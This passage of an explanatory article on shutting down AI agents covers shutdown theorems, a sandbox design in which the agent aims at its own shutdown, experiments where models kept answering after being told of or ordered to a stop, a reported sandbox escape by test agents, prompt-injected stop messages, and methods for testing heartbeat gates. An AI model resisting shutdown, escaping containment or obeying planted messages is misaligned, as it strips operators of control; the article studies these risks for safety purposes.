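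That would not matter if agents had no preference about the button, but the second theorem suggests that they often will. A useful agent has to distinguish finely between better and worse outcomes, so it will usually rank continuing to run either above or below being shut down. The third theorem concerns patience, which makes an agent useful for long jobs. A patient agent gives the future nearly as much weight as the present, so it will accept a loss now to influence the button later, and the more patient it is, the larger the loss it will accept.

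The theorems depend on several conditions, and Thornley presents the theorems as a guide for designers, who have to make an agent break at least one of those conditions. On a first look, Thornley found no condition that was clearly both feasible to break and likely to help.

Thorstad disputes one condition, that the agent cares only about outcomes and not about whether it tampered with the button to get them. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting it finds on a walk than leave it, but drops it when told. An agent with some regard for people's wishes might likewise prefer to keep running until somebody asks it to stop. The request is also a warning that continuing may do harm. This is a good reply to Thorstad's target, the argument that AI could cause an existential catastrophe because nobody could shut it down, since an agent need not be perfectly obedient to heed an urgent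 warning of disaster. The reply is less reassuring for a company that wants to halt an ordinary job, where the agent may see no harm in finishing.

A stricter requirement, from *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), is that once somebody has ordered a stop, blocking it must always be the worse choice. An ordinary scoring system can't guarantee this. If an agent loses 1,000 points for blocking a stop and gains 10 points for each hour it spends on the task, it scores higher by blocking whenever that gives it more than 100 extra hours. Perez explains that the penalty would have to be infinitely larger than any reward for the task, which means ranking the stop command above every other objective. Whether training can instil such a ranking is a separate problem.

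### A goal that pushes towards the stop

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) builds on earlier proposals to explore the opposite approach, in which the agent's main goal is to be switched off and useful work is second best. An agent too weak to reach its off switch does the work, but one strong enough to be dangerous can reach the switch and turns itself off.

Conitzer places the agent inside two sandboxes, or isolated computing environments, one within the other, with the off switch between them. The outer sandbox is as strong as its builders can make it. The inner one is deliberately weak, so that an agent with any worrying ability can get out. For example, if the builders worry that the agent might gain unrestricted web access, they can set up a web page that shuts the agent down as soon as it visits.

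In outline, this is much like the automatic brake. The agent's goal constantly pushes towards a stop, the inner sandbox holds it back, and the system stops if the sandbox fails. But nobody has to instil air pressure in the piston, and a gauge can measure it. The agent's goal would be a product of training, held in the same unreadable parameters as everything else it had learned. Conitzer's informal proof assumes that an agent able to reach the switch will immediately choose to press it, but the paper gives reasons to doubt this. Training to complete every task might lead the agent to postpone its shutdown until it had finished its other work. The agent might also have learned a goal that looks right only in the situations its developers checked. The goal therefore can't be relied on for a constant push, as air pressure can, until someone has established that the push is there.

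The push also responds to the wrong event for a heartbeat. It stops an agent that has become too capable, but it does not by itself stop an ordinary agent when a controller withholds permission. It might at least make that agent less inclined to resist.

The proof needs three further assumptions. The builders must have foreseen every dangerous ability, abilities must grow in steps small enough for a warning to come in time, and people must stop building stronger agents once one has shut itself down. Conitzer worries that people would instead strengthen the inner sandbox and start again to get the work out of the agent, much as railway staff grew used to pulling release cords. An agent with the goal of shutting down might also use destructive means to achieve it, or create other agents to make sure it happens. Conitzer proposes the arrangement only as an addition to other safeguards.

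### What the shutdown experiments found

The best-known experiment is by Schlatter and colleagues (2026), and both Thorstad and Perez describe it. In more than 100,000 trials, thirteen models worked through a series of mathematics problems. Partway through, a message told them that asking for the next problem would shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it went on to answer later problems. Thorstad reports that three of the most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of trials.

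Thorstad finds this unsurprising, because the models had a task to finish and nobody had asked them to allow the shutdown. When the user's message included that request, the rate fell to zero for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that the shutdown took priority over every other instruction lowered its rate to 2 per cent. Perez reports higher rates, up to 97 per cent for some models, even under an explicit instruction to allow shutdown. Thorstad and Perez may be describing different versions of the test. Perez also reports that most models resisted more when the instruction was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that are supposed to take priority over the user's.

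The DeepMind team eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining more clearly how to allow the shutdown. The resistance also disappeared when the team told the models they were being shut down because a more capable system would replace them. Unclear instructions probably explain much of the original result. But an operator in a hurry may also give unclear instructions, so the result still matters for anyone who plans to stop an agent by telling it to stop.

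People often set a lower figure from Chen and colleagues against these. They found that models took a risky action in 15.8 per cent of scenarios that involved a threat of shutdown or tighter restrictions, and in 26 per cent of those that offered a tempting short cut. The experiment did not test whether the models would halt, and the risky action might have been a lie or a leak, so the 15.8 per cent does not measure how often models refuse to stop. A model judged whether the actions were risky, although people who checked a sample of 60 agreed with its judgements 95 per cent of the time.

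The October 2026 tests by Biyani and colleagues come closest to showing what a controller wants to know. The researchers gave seven models from American and Chinese companies 63,000 requests to stop, in six wordings, at various points in recorded programming work. Each model could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its operator. On average, the models failed to stop in 0.8, 3.6 and 1.4 per cent of cases in the three sets of recordings. At the overall average, about 19 of every 1,000 agents would carry on after such a request. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 failed to stop in at most 0.3 per cent of cases in every set.

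A separate experiment removed the signature check. Another used prompt injection, placing a message to stop in a file or database result that the agent read. The following figures are for Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks.

| Model | Failed to stop, signature check available | Failed to stop, no signature check | Stopped by a planted message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
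| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

When models could not check who sent a request, those that most readily obeyed genuine requests also tended to obey planted ones. Fable 5 ignored nearly all the planted messages, but also almost a quarter of the genuine ones. Suspicion is sensible when the sender can't be verified, so some of what looks like resistance is caution. Perez describes an agent without this caution that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative powers to a stranger who had copied its owner's display name.

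Caution does not explain all the failures. In the recordings of real developers' work, about 61 per cent of the failures came after the model had checked the signature and found it genuine. Some models wrote that they wanted to finish the job first. Kimi treated a warning that its budget was nearly used up, with an order to stop, as a reason to hurry: "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget." In one of the other sets, the models gave no explanation for about half the failures, so even a controller who reads everything a model writes will often not learn why it carried on.

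The drop from around 90 per cent in the first experiment to around 2 per cent in this one does not measure progress. In the basic version of the earlier test, models were told of a shutdown but not asked to permit it, while here they received a direct order. Biyani and colleagues also blocked the commands that models issued and recorded only their answers, and all the tasks involved programming. Most importantly, an agent that persuaded its operator never to send the request would have scored as perfectly obedient. The rates are therefore weak evidence of how often agents in use try to avoid a stop, and Perez notes that nobody has figures for this.

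### Whether an outside stop makes motives irrelevant

Thornley observes that nobody needs to know the goals of MuZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind. As far as anyone can tell, it has no information that people could switch it off, and it couldn't prevent them, so whether it stops depends only on them. Some argue that designers should put every AI agent in the same position. Perez points out that a model's refusal to stop is only text, and an operator can still cut off the agent program that would act on it. Dobrin and Chmiel likewise build the stop into how a company deploys the agent, so that it works whether or not the agent's incentives favour stopping. On this view, a bank can refuse an agent's payment without understanding the 27-billion-parameter model behind it.

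Others argue that this kind of stop becomes less effective as agents grow more capable. Perez notes that a train resists stopping only through its momentum, while a capable agent can model the mechanisms meant to halt it and act to defeat them. A designer who knows a train's weight and speed can fit suitable brakes, and the train will not adapt to resist them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, which detected and stopped them without knowing whose they were. Conitzer adds that even a strong sandbox needs some outside connection for the agent to be useful, and that this connection limits how well the sandbox can contain it. An agent that can send messages may be able to persuade a person to change the sandbox from outside.

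The first side is right about a gate that has already closed, because a service that refuses every request without a fresh heartbeat does so regardless of what the model intends. The experiments on refusing a stop tested requests addressed to the model, which is the weakest place for a stop, rather than a gate like this. But somebody has to decide to withhold the heartbeat, and the agent may have shaped the evidence for that decision. Until then the gate lets permitted actions through, and an agent with bad aims could do a lot of damage using only those. A gate is also software with flaws, which a capable agent may find quickly if it is looking for them and may never find otherwise. How much protection a company needs from its gate therefore depends partly on the agent's motives, which the gate was supposed to make irrelevant.

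A well-placed gate is still more dependable than the methods for shaping an agent's motives. Chen and colleagues tried telling GPT-4.1 to avoid anything legally or ethically questionable. Risky actions fell only from 20 to 17 per cent of scenarios, because the instruction prevented some but caused others where the model had previously behaved well. Training may do better. Thorstad describes work by Cullen and colleagues (2026), who trained agents in small grid puzzles to have no preference between longer and shorter runs, which removes a reason to resist shutdown. But such an agent will pass up a longer run about half the time, however much more it could achieve in one.

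The sensible test is how much an agent can influence the process for stopping it. An agent that sorts invoices and cannot access the gate or influence the people who run it is close to MuZero's position, so the company does not need to know its motives. An agent that maintains the company's servers may have to update the machine that runs the gate, and one that writes the daily report to its supervisor supplies the evidence for stopping it. The company should first try to remove these agents' control over the gate and the report. If it cannot, it needs good evidence of how each agent behaves when it expects to be stopped, which present methods may not be able to provide.

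## Testing the stop and judging whether it works

A company can test what its gate and services do when the heartbeat ends, even though it may never be sure what a model will do when the model expects a stop. Railways have long tested brakes this way. Before a train leaves, the crew applies the brake at one end and checks what happens at the other.

### The continuity test

Transport Canada's *Railway freight and passenger train brake inspection and safety rules* (2023) define continuity as the ability to send a signal between the leading locomotive and the rear of the last vehicle. The driver's gauge can't establish this, because if something blocks the pipe behind the third coach of a vacuum-braked train, the ejector still draws a good vacuum in the first three and the gauge looks normal. The Vacuum Brake Co. therefore gave the guard a gauge too, and told the guard to report any reading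 below 18 inches. The guard also had to check every coupling and make sure the last hose was on its plug.

Even normal readings on two gauges may not show that the brake works. At Seven Kings both gauges read normal despite the newspaper in the hose, and in later tests the vacuum disappeared from every coach, but far too slowly. A guard who watched the needle fall without timing it might have approved the train.

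*Terminal Tests*, a page from a United States Army railway manual, describes a fuller check for compressed-air brakes. The check starts only when a gauge at the rear shows nearly full pressure. The driver then lets out enough air to lower the pressure by 15 pounds per square inch, and judges from the length and force of the blast whether the pipe is open from end to end. A closed cock near the engine leaves less air to escape, so the blast is short. Inspectors also look at the brakes on each car.

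*An automatic brake continuity testing facility for 2-pipe air-braked freight trains* (Hutchings, 1977) records that British crews had to test brake continuity at the start of a journey and after most changes to the train's make-up. On a freight train without an air-braked van, the guard had to walk to do the test. In the Edinburgh runaway, the crew did the test, but somebody then knocked the brake cock shut. RAIB adds that the locomotive's own brakes worked well enough to hide the loss of the other brakes until the train was nearing the city.

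An obedient agent can hide a broken gate in the same way. If the agent program detects the missing heartbeat and stops making requests, nobody learns whether the gate would have refused them.

### The conditions of 1889

A section of the *Regulation of Railways Act 1889*, which Parliament passed after the Armagh rail disaster, set out what a continuous brake had to do. Regulations repealed the section in Great Britain in 1997, but it still makes a good checklist.

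| Condition in the Act | Question about an agent | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| "instantaneous in action" | How long after the heartbeat stops does the last effect occur? | Badly |
| The driver and guards can apply it | Can at least two people each stop the agent alone, and have they tried? | Well |
| "self-applying in the event of any failure in the continuity of its action" | If any link in the signal breaks, do effects stop without anyone acting? | Well |
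| It works on every vehicle, with or without passengers | Does the stop cover every sub-agent, queue, scheduled job and credential? | Badly |
| "in regular use in daily working" | When did somebody last stop this agent, and what happened? | Partly |
| Durable materials, easily maintained | What has changed since the last test, and who repairs the stop? | Badly |

No railway brake was instantaneous, but an inspector in 1889 could tell a prompt one from a slow one. An agent's designer mostly chooses how long it takes to stop, so nobody can judge whether it stops promptly enough until someone writes down a limit. Forty seconds may be acceptable for an agent that sorts invoices but far too long for one that trades shares.

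Coverage is harder to test. An inspector could walk along a train and count a fixed set of vehicles, but an agent may start a sub-agent during the inspection or find a route that nobody designed. Perez reports that in the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another communicated through a shared store of software components, which they were meant to read but not modify. An assessor working from the design documents would have had little reason to list that store.

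Iron brake parts wear slowly, and an inspector can see the wear, but a single software update can disable an agent's stop overnight and leave no visible sign. Khan recorded the exact version of every framework in the tests and checked two neighbouring releases of LangGraph. A company that updates its agent program every week needs to be able to test the stop every week, which in practice requires an automated test.

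Daily use was perhaps the cleverest of the conditions. A driver who brakes at every station also tests the brake each time. Services check heartbeats thousands of times a day, but they accept almost all of them, so these checks rarely test whether a service will refuse one. A company can fix this by sending each service a harmless request with an expired heartbeat every few minutes and raising an alarm if the service accepts it. The US *Code of Federal Regulations* has a similar rule for freight trains with electronically controlled brakes. A device at the rear must confirm the continuity of the brake pipe and cable and send a status message at least once a second, and the railway may not run the train without the device.

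The Act's conditions do not cover holding a train after it has stopped or deciding when it may go again, so an assessor has to add conditions for both.

### Before cutting the signal

The assessor should decide what counts as failure before the test starts. Khan fixed a single yes-or-no condition for each test in advance, and counted an action as having happened at the moment when the tool could no longer take it back, such as when it handed over an email for delivery. Without a rule like this, it is easy to explain away a payment that arrived two seconds late. A design should fail if any of these things happens:

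- an effect occurs at a receiving service after the time limit
- an effect arrives by a route that is not on the assessor's list
- the same action takes effect twice
- work resumes before somebody has authorised it

If the records for any route are missing or contradict each other, the design has not passed. Zhu and Wang call this verdict Indeterminate, and the remedy is to get the records and repeat the test.

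The assessor next lists the routes by which an agent's authority can continue after its own program has ended. Those named by Zhu and Wang include child processes, credentials, open sessions, queued messages, timers, reservations, retries, and webhooks, which are requests that one service sends to another when an event occurs. The assessor should note which company controls each route, since a test may need that company's permission.

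The first version of the list will probably be incomplete. One way to check it is to take a month of records from the bank, the mail server and the database, and trace every effect of the agent's work to a route on the list. If a refund matches none of the routes, the list is missing one.

In the early runs, a simple script should replace the model, as it did in Khan's main tests. The script can request a harmless action several times a second, such as a one-penny payment between two of the company's own accounts, and ignore every refusal and every instruction to stop. If the gate holds against this script, it doesn't rely on the agent's cooperation. Later runs should use the real agent, because it may use routes that the script does not.

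### Cutting, timing and repeating

The assessor cuts the signal at one point at a time: the program that issues heartbeats, its connection to the agents, the agents' connection to the gate, the gate itself, and the gate's connection to each service. Each cut needs to be tested twice, once by closing the connection so that the program at the other end receives an error, and once by dropping messages without an error. Programmers usually plan for the error, but a program that receives nothing may keep using the last answer it got.

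The timing of the cut affects the result. With ten-second heartbeats and a 40-second exposure window, an agent gets the full 40 seconds only if the heartbeat program dies just after signing. If the cuts come at random moments, the exposure will average about 35 seconds and the test will seldom show the worst case. Some cuts should therefore come immediately after a heartbeat.

The assessor should judge the stop by the time of the last effect in the receiving service's own records. An agent's log shows what the agent requested and a gate's log shows what the gate released, but for a payment, only the bank's records show when the money moved. The assessor compares the clocks before the test, because a two-second difference between them could make a failure look like a pass. The assessor should also keep watching well past the limit, for as long as the longest delay of any route on the list.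 If one route is a job that runs at three in the morning, for example, the test has to continue until after three.

One clean run proves little about a fault that appears only sometimes. If the stop fails with probability *p* each time, independently, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If the stop fails with probability *p* on each run, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*. Thirty clean runs rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only failure rates above about 10 per cent, while 300 rule out rates above about 1 per cent. A script can do 300 one-minute runs in five hours. The figures hold only for the conditions of the test, so even a thousand runs on a quiet network do not establish the failure rate on a busy one.

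The next runs add sub-agents and queued work. The script starts one sub-agent just before the cut and another just after it, while the last heartbeat is still valid. It also leaves a message in every queue and sets a timer to go off after the limit.

Then the assessor repeats everything under load. Railways have a running brake test for a comparable reason, because a brake that passes at a standstill may still be weak at speed. After an incident at Loughborough in March 2020, RAIB's *Report 10/2020* (2020) noted that the driver had not done an adequate running test at the start of the journey, and drew attention to the importance of doing it properly. For an agent, load lengthens queues and slows the gate. Khan's gate could handle about 12,000 requests a second while saving each decision to disk. A company relying on a figure like that should test the gate at 15,000 requests a second to check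 that it doesn't start letting requests through unchecked, which would be a much more serious problem than making agents wait.

With the signal still off, the assessor restarts each machine in turn, including the one that runs the gate. Nothing should take effect. Zhu and Wang tested one case in which the system restarted after the stop and another in which a leftover process tried to continue. The service refused the late job in both cases.

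The test itself also needs checking. Zhu and Wang altered 44 of their records so that each still looked intact but described something their rules forbid, and a separately written checker rejected all 44. A company can do a cruder version by deliberately leaving the heartbeat check off one service without telling the assessor which one. If the assessor reports no problems, the test method is at fault.

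### A payment that waited in a queue

Suppose an agent pays a company's suppliers. It pays small invoices directly through a payment service and queues large ones, which a worker program on another machine pays with its own credential. Heartbeats come every ten seconds, and the limit is 40 seconds. At noon the assessor lets one heartbeat through and then cuts the signal.

| Time | What happens | Seconds after the last heartbeat |
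|---|---|---|
| 12:00:00 | The heartbeat program signs its last heartbeat, then stops | 0 |
| 12:00:25 | The agent puts an £1,800 payment in the queue, which accepts it | 25 |
| 12:00:39 | The payment service makes its last direct payment for the agent | 39 |
| 12:00:40 | The payment service refuses the agent's next request | 40 |
| 12:00:55 | The watchdog ends the agent program | 55 |
| 12:03:05 | The worker reaches the message and pays the £1,800 | 185 |

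The design misses its 40-second limit by 145 seconds, because the company's money moved 185 seconds after the last heartbeat. Judged only by its own requests, the agent would pass by one second, since its log shows no payment after 12:00:39 and the dashboard lists it as stopped.

Whether anybody notices the fault depends on the length of the queue. The worker takes two seconds over each job, and at noon this job waited 160 seconds behind 80 jobs from other departments. With only five jobs ahead, the worker would have paid the £1,800 at 12:00:35, and the design would have passed the test.

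Switching off the worker would hold up the other departments' legitimate payments. It is better for the worker to check the agent's permission immediately before paying, using the newest heartbeat from the agent's controller. At 12:03:05 that heartbeat would be 185 seconds old, so the worker would refuse to pay. A healthy agent's newest heartbeat would be only a few seconds old, however long its job had waited. If the worker checked the heartbeat that came with the message instead, it would refuse every job that had waited more than 40 seconds, including jobs from a healthy agent.

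After this repair, the assessor runs the test again with 80 jobs in the queue, and then with 800.

### Starting again

When a driver restores the vacuum, the brakes come off, but the train stays where it is until the driver also opens the steam regulator. With an agent, a returning heartbeat can both lift the stop and restart the agent's actions. The services accept requests again, so a program that has spent ten minutes retrying a payment gets it through. Factory engineers guard against this by requiring that releasing an emergency-stop button only allows somebody to start the machine, and does not restart it.

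An agent that only reads documents can carry on as soon as its heartbeat returns, since little can go wrong. For an agent that pays, deletes or publishes, the gate should record the stop and keep blocking actions until a person clears it. The signal may have returned only because a machine rebooted and started the heartbeat program automatically, while the person who stopped the agent was still investigating. Even after a real network fault, the agent's plan may be out of date, for example because somebody has since paid the invoice by hand.

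Clearing false stops takes little time if they are rare. In the earlier example, one person could clear a day's scattered stops among 1,000 agents in under an hour. After an outage that stops all of them, staff can use one decision to restart every agent stopped by the same fault, once somebody has checked for unfinished work.

Who approves a restart should depend on why the agent stopped. If the records show only a network fault, the operator on duty can restart it. If somebody withheld the heartbeat deliberately, that person or a named deputy should agree to the restart, along with whoever is responsible for the accounts or data the agent can change. Neither the engineer who repaired the fault nor the manager waiting for the agent's output should be the only one to approve the repair. No agent should be able to give approval or start the heartbeat program.

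Before agreeing, they need to know what caused the stop, what the agent left unfinished, and whether anything still in a queue could run. They also need to end any override switched on during the trouble. If the repair changed a tool, a credential or the gate, the signal-cutting test comes first, just as a train needs a continuity test after it is changed.

The agent should then restart under a new authority. In Zhu and Wang's scheme, each period of authority has a number, and a stop permanently retires that number. If the agent stopped under number 7, it restarts under number 8, and services keep refusing any message that carries a 7. If a job is worth keeping, someone must approve it again under the new number.

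Aviation has had to develop rules of this kind. Perez describes how the United States grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, days after a second crash and before anyone had established the cause. The order set no date for the aircraft's return, and the regulator lifted it in November 2020 with a list of corrections that every aircraft needed before it flew again. A few days of preliminary evidence was enough to justify the stop, but the restart required proof that the danger had gone. The same imbalance makes sense for agents, at least when somebody stopped them on purpose.

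After Anthropic withdrew two models in June 2026, it trained a filter to block the weakness the government had pointed to, then restored access in stages, though no law required that sequence. A company restarting its own agent might limit it to reading for an hour, then allow payments under £100 for a day, then let it resume normal work.

### What the law requires

The European Union has the most direct legal requirement. Article 14(4)(e) of its AI Act covers high-risk systems, including many used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The people overseeing such a system must be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to "a halt in a safe state".

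This was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed it. According to National Law Review, that regulation has been in force since 27 July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products already covered by EU safety law. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* confirms that these dates are fixed.

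The supplier must build in the stop and describe the human oversight measures in its instructions. Under Article 26(5), the company using the system must suspend it if there is reason to think that following those instructions could create a risk. Perez objects that this company has no independent way to find such a risk, because the supplier wrote the instructions. The Act sets no time limit for the stop and does not define a safe state. It requires a chain of notifications, but nobody has to confirm that the system has stopped running. A company could therefore comply with the Act's wording and still fail the test with the £1,800 payment.

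Seven of the forty instruments in Perez's survey have binding stop requirements: the EU's Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two laws each from China and Korea, and one from Vietnam. The survey ended in 2026 and counted enacted laws not yet in force. Only the EU's Act, Vietnam's law and one of the Korean laws are aimed at a system in operation. Most of the others require a service or its use to be stopped. California's, for example, requires a supplier to cancel a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has disabled the labelling of AI-generated content.

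The Korean law lets the head of any central government agency request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. Perez doubts that a power spread so widely would work in an emergency. In the United States, the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in July 2026 that Congress has not passed, would require large developers to maintain the ability to shut their systems down. An assessor might borrow a provision from Microsoft's voluntary 2022 standard, which requires developers to describe how to reverse a release or turn a feature off, and how long the change takes to reach every place where the system runs.

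### What the incident record shows

Perez also used the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses, to study how often anybody stops an AI system that is doing harm. Perez coded 1,400 incidents, dropped 187 in which AI was incidental, and found no stop in 972 of the remaining 1,213 (80 per cent).

Among the 241 incidents that did end in a stop, the stop was most often a private decision, such as a developer withdrawing a product. Only 32 were technical cut-offs inside the system. In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, one was available and nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop was possible, but Perez judged that legal authority was missing in 506 cases and technology in 126.

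Two AI systems did the first round of coding, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex. Each read the same reports and neither saw the other's answers. They agreed on 80 per cent of incidents about what had stopped the system, if anything, and on 60 per cent about whether a stop would have been feasible. Because most incidents have the same answer, "no stop", some of that agreement would occur by luck. A standard measure called Cohen's kappa allows for this:

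$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Perez reports a kappa of 0.46 for the stop, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. That implies chance agreement of about 63 per cent, so the observed 80 per cent is only about 17 percentage points better than chance. Kappa for feasibility was lower, at 0.32.

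Perez settled the disagreements by judgement and by rules registered in advance, which mostly resolved doubtful cases against the article's argument. Resolving those cases the other way raises the share of incidents without a stop to about 86 per cent. The share was 82.6 per cent among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically. The headline figure is therefore fairly stable, but two models can make the same mistake. Perez re-read 24 of the harder incidents on which the models had agreed and found that five needed correcting.

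The definition of a stop is also hard to apply. A shopping centre's withdrawal of its security robots within days of one hitting a child didn't count as a stop, because the harm was already over. Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests after a car killed a pedestrian did count, although the two cases are hard to distinguish.

The split between missing authority and missing technology is weaker evidence. One coding rule put harms from AI-generated content spread through platforms, such as faked videos, under missing legal authority, and Claude cited that rule in 331 of the 506 cases. Someone who thinks the real obstacle is that fakes are hard to detect would classify many of those cases under missing technology.

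The 80 per cent also can't be used as a failure rate for stops, because the database collects things that went wrong, and a gate that blocks a bad payment seldom makes the news. For an assessor, the more relevant group is the 120 incidents involving systems that act over several steps with little supervision. A person or a mechanism stopped 32 per cent of these, compared with 18 per cent for systems that don't act on their own. Where a stop was possible but absent, the missing part was technical in 30 cases out of 35. Of those 30, 15 involved vehicles, eight involved robots and only six involved software agents.
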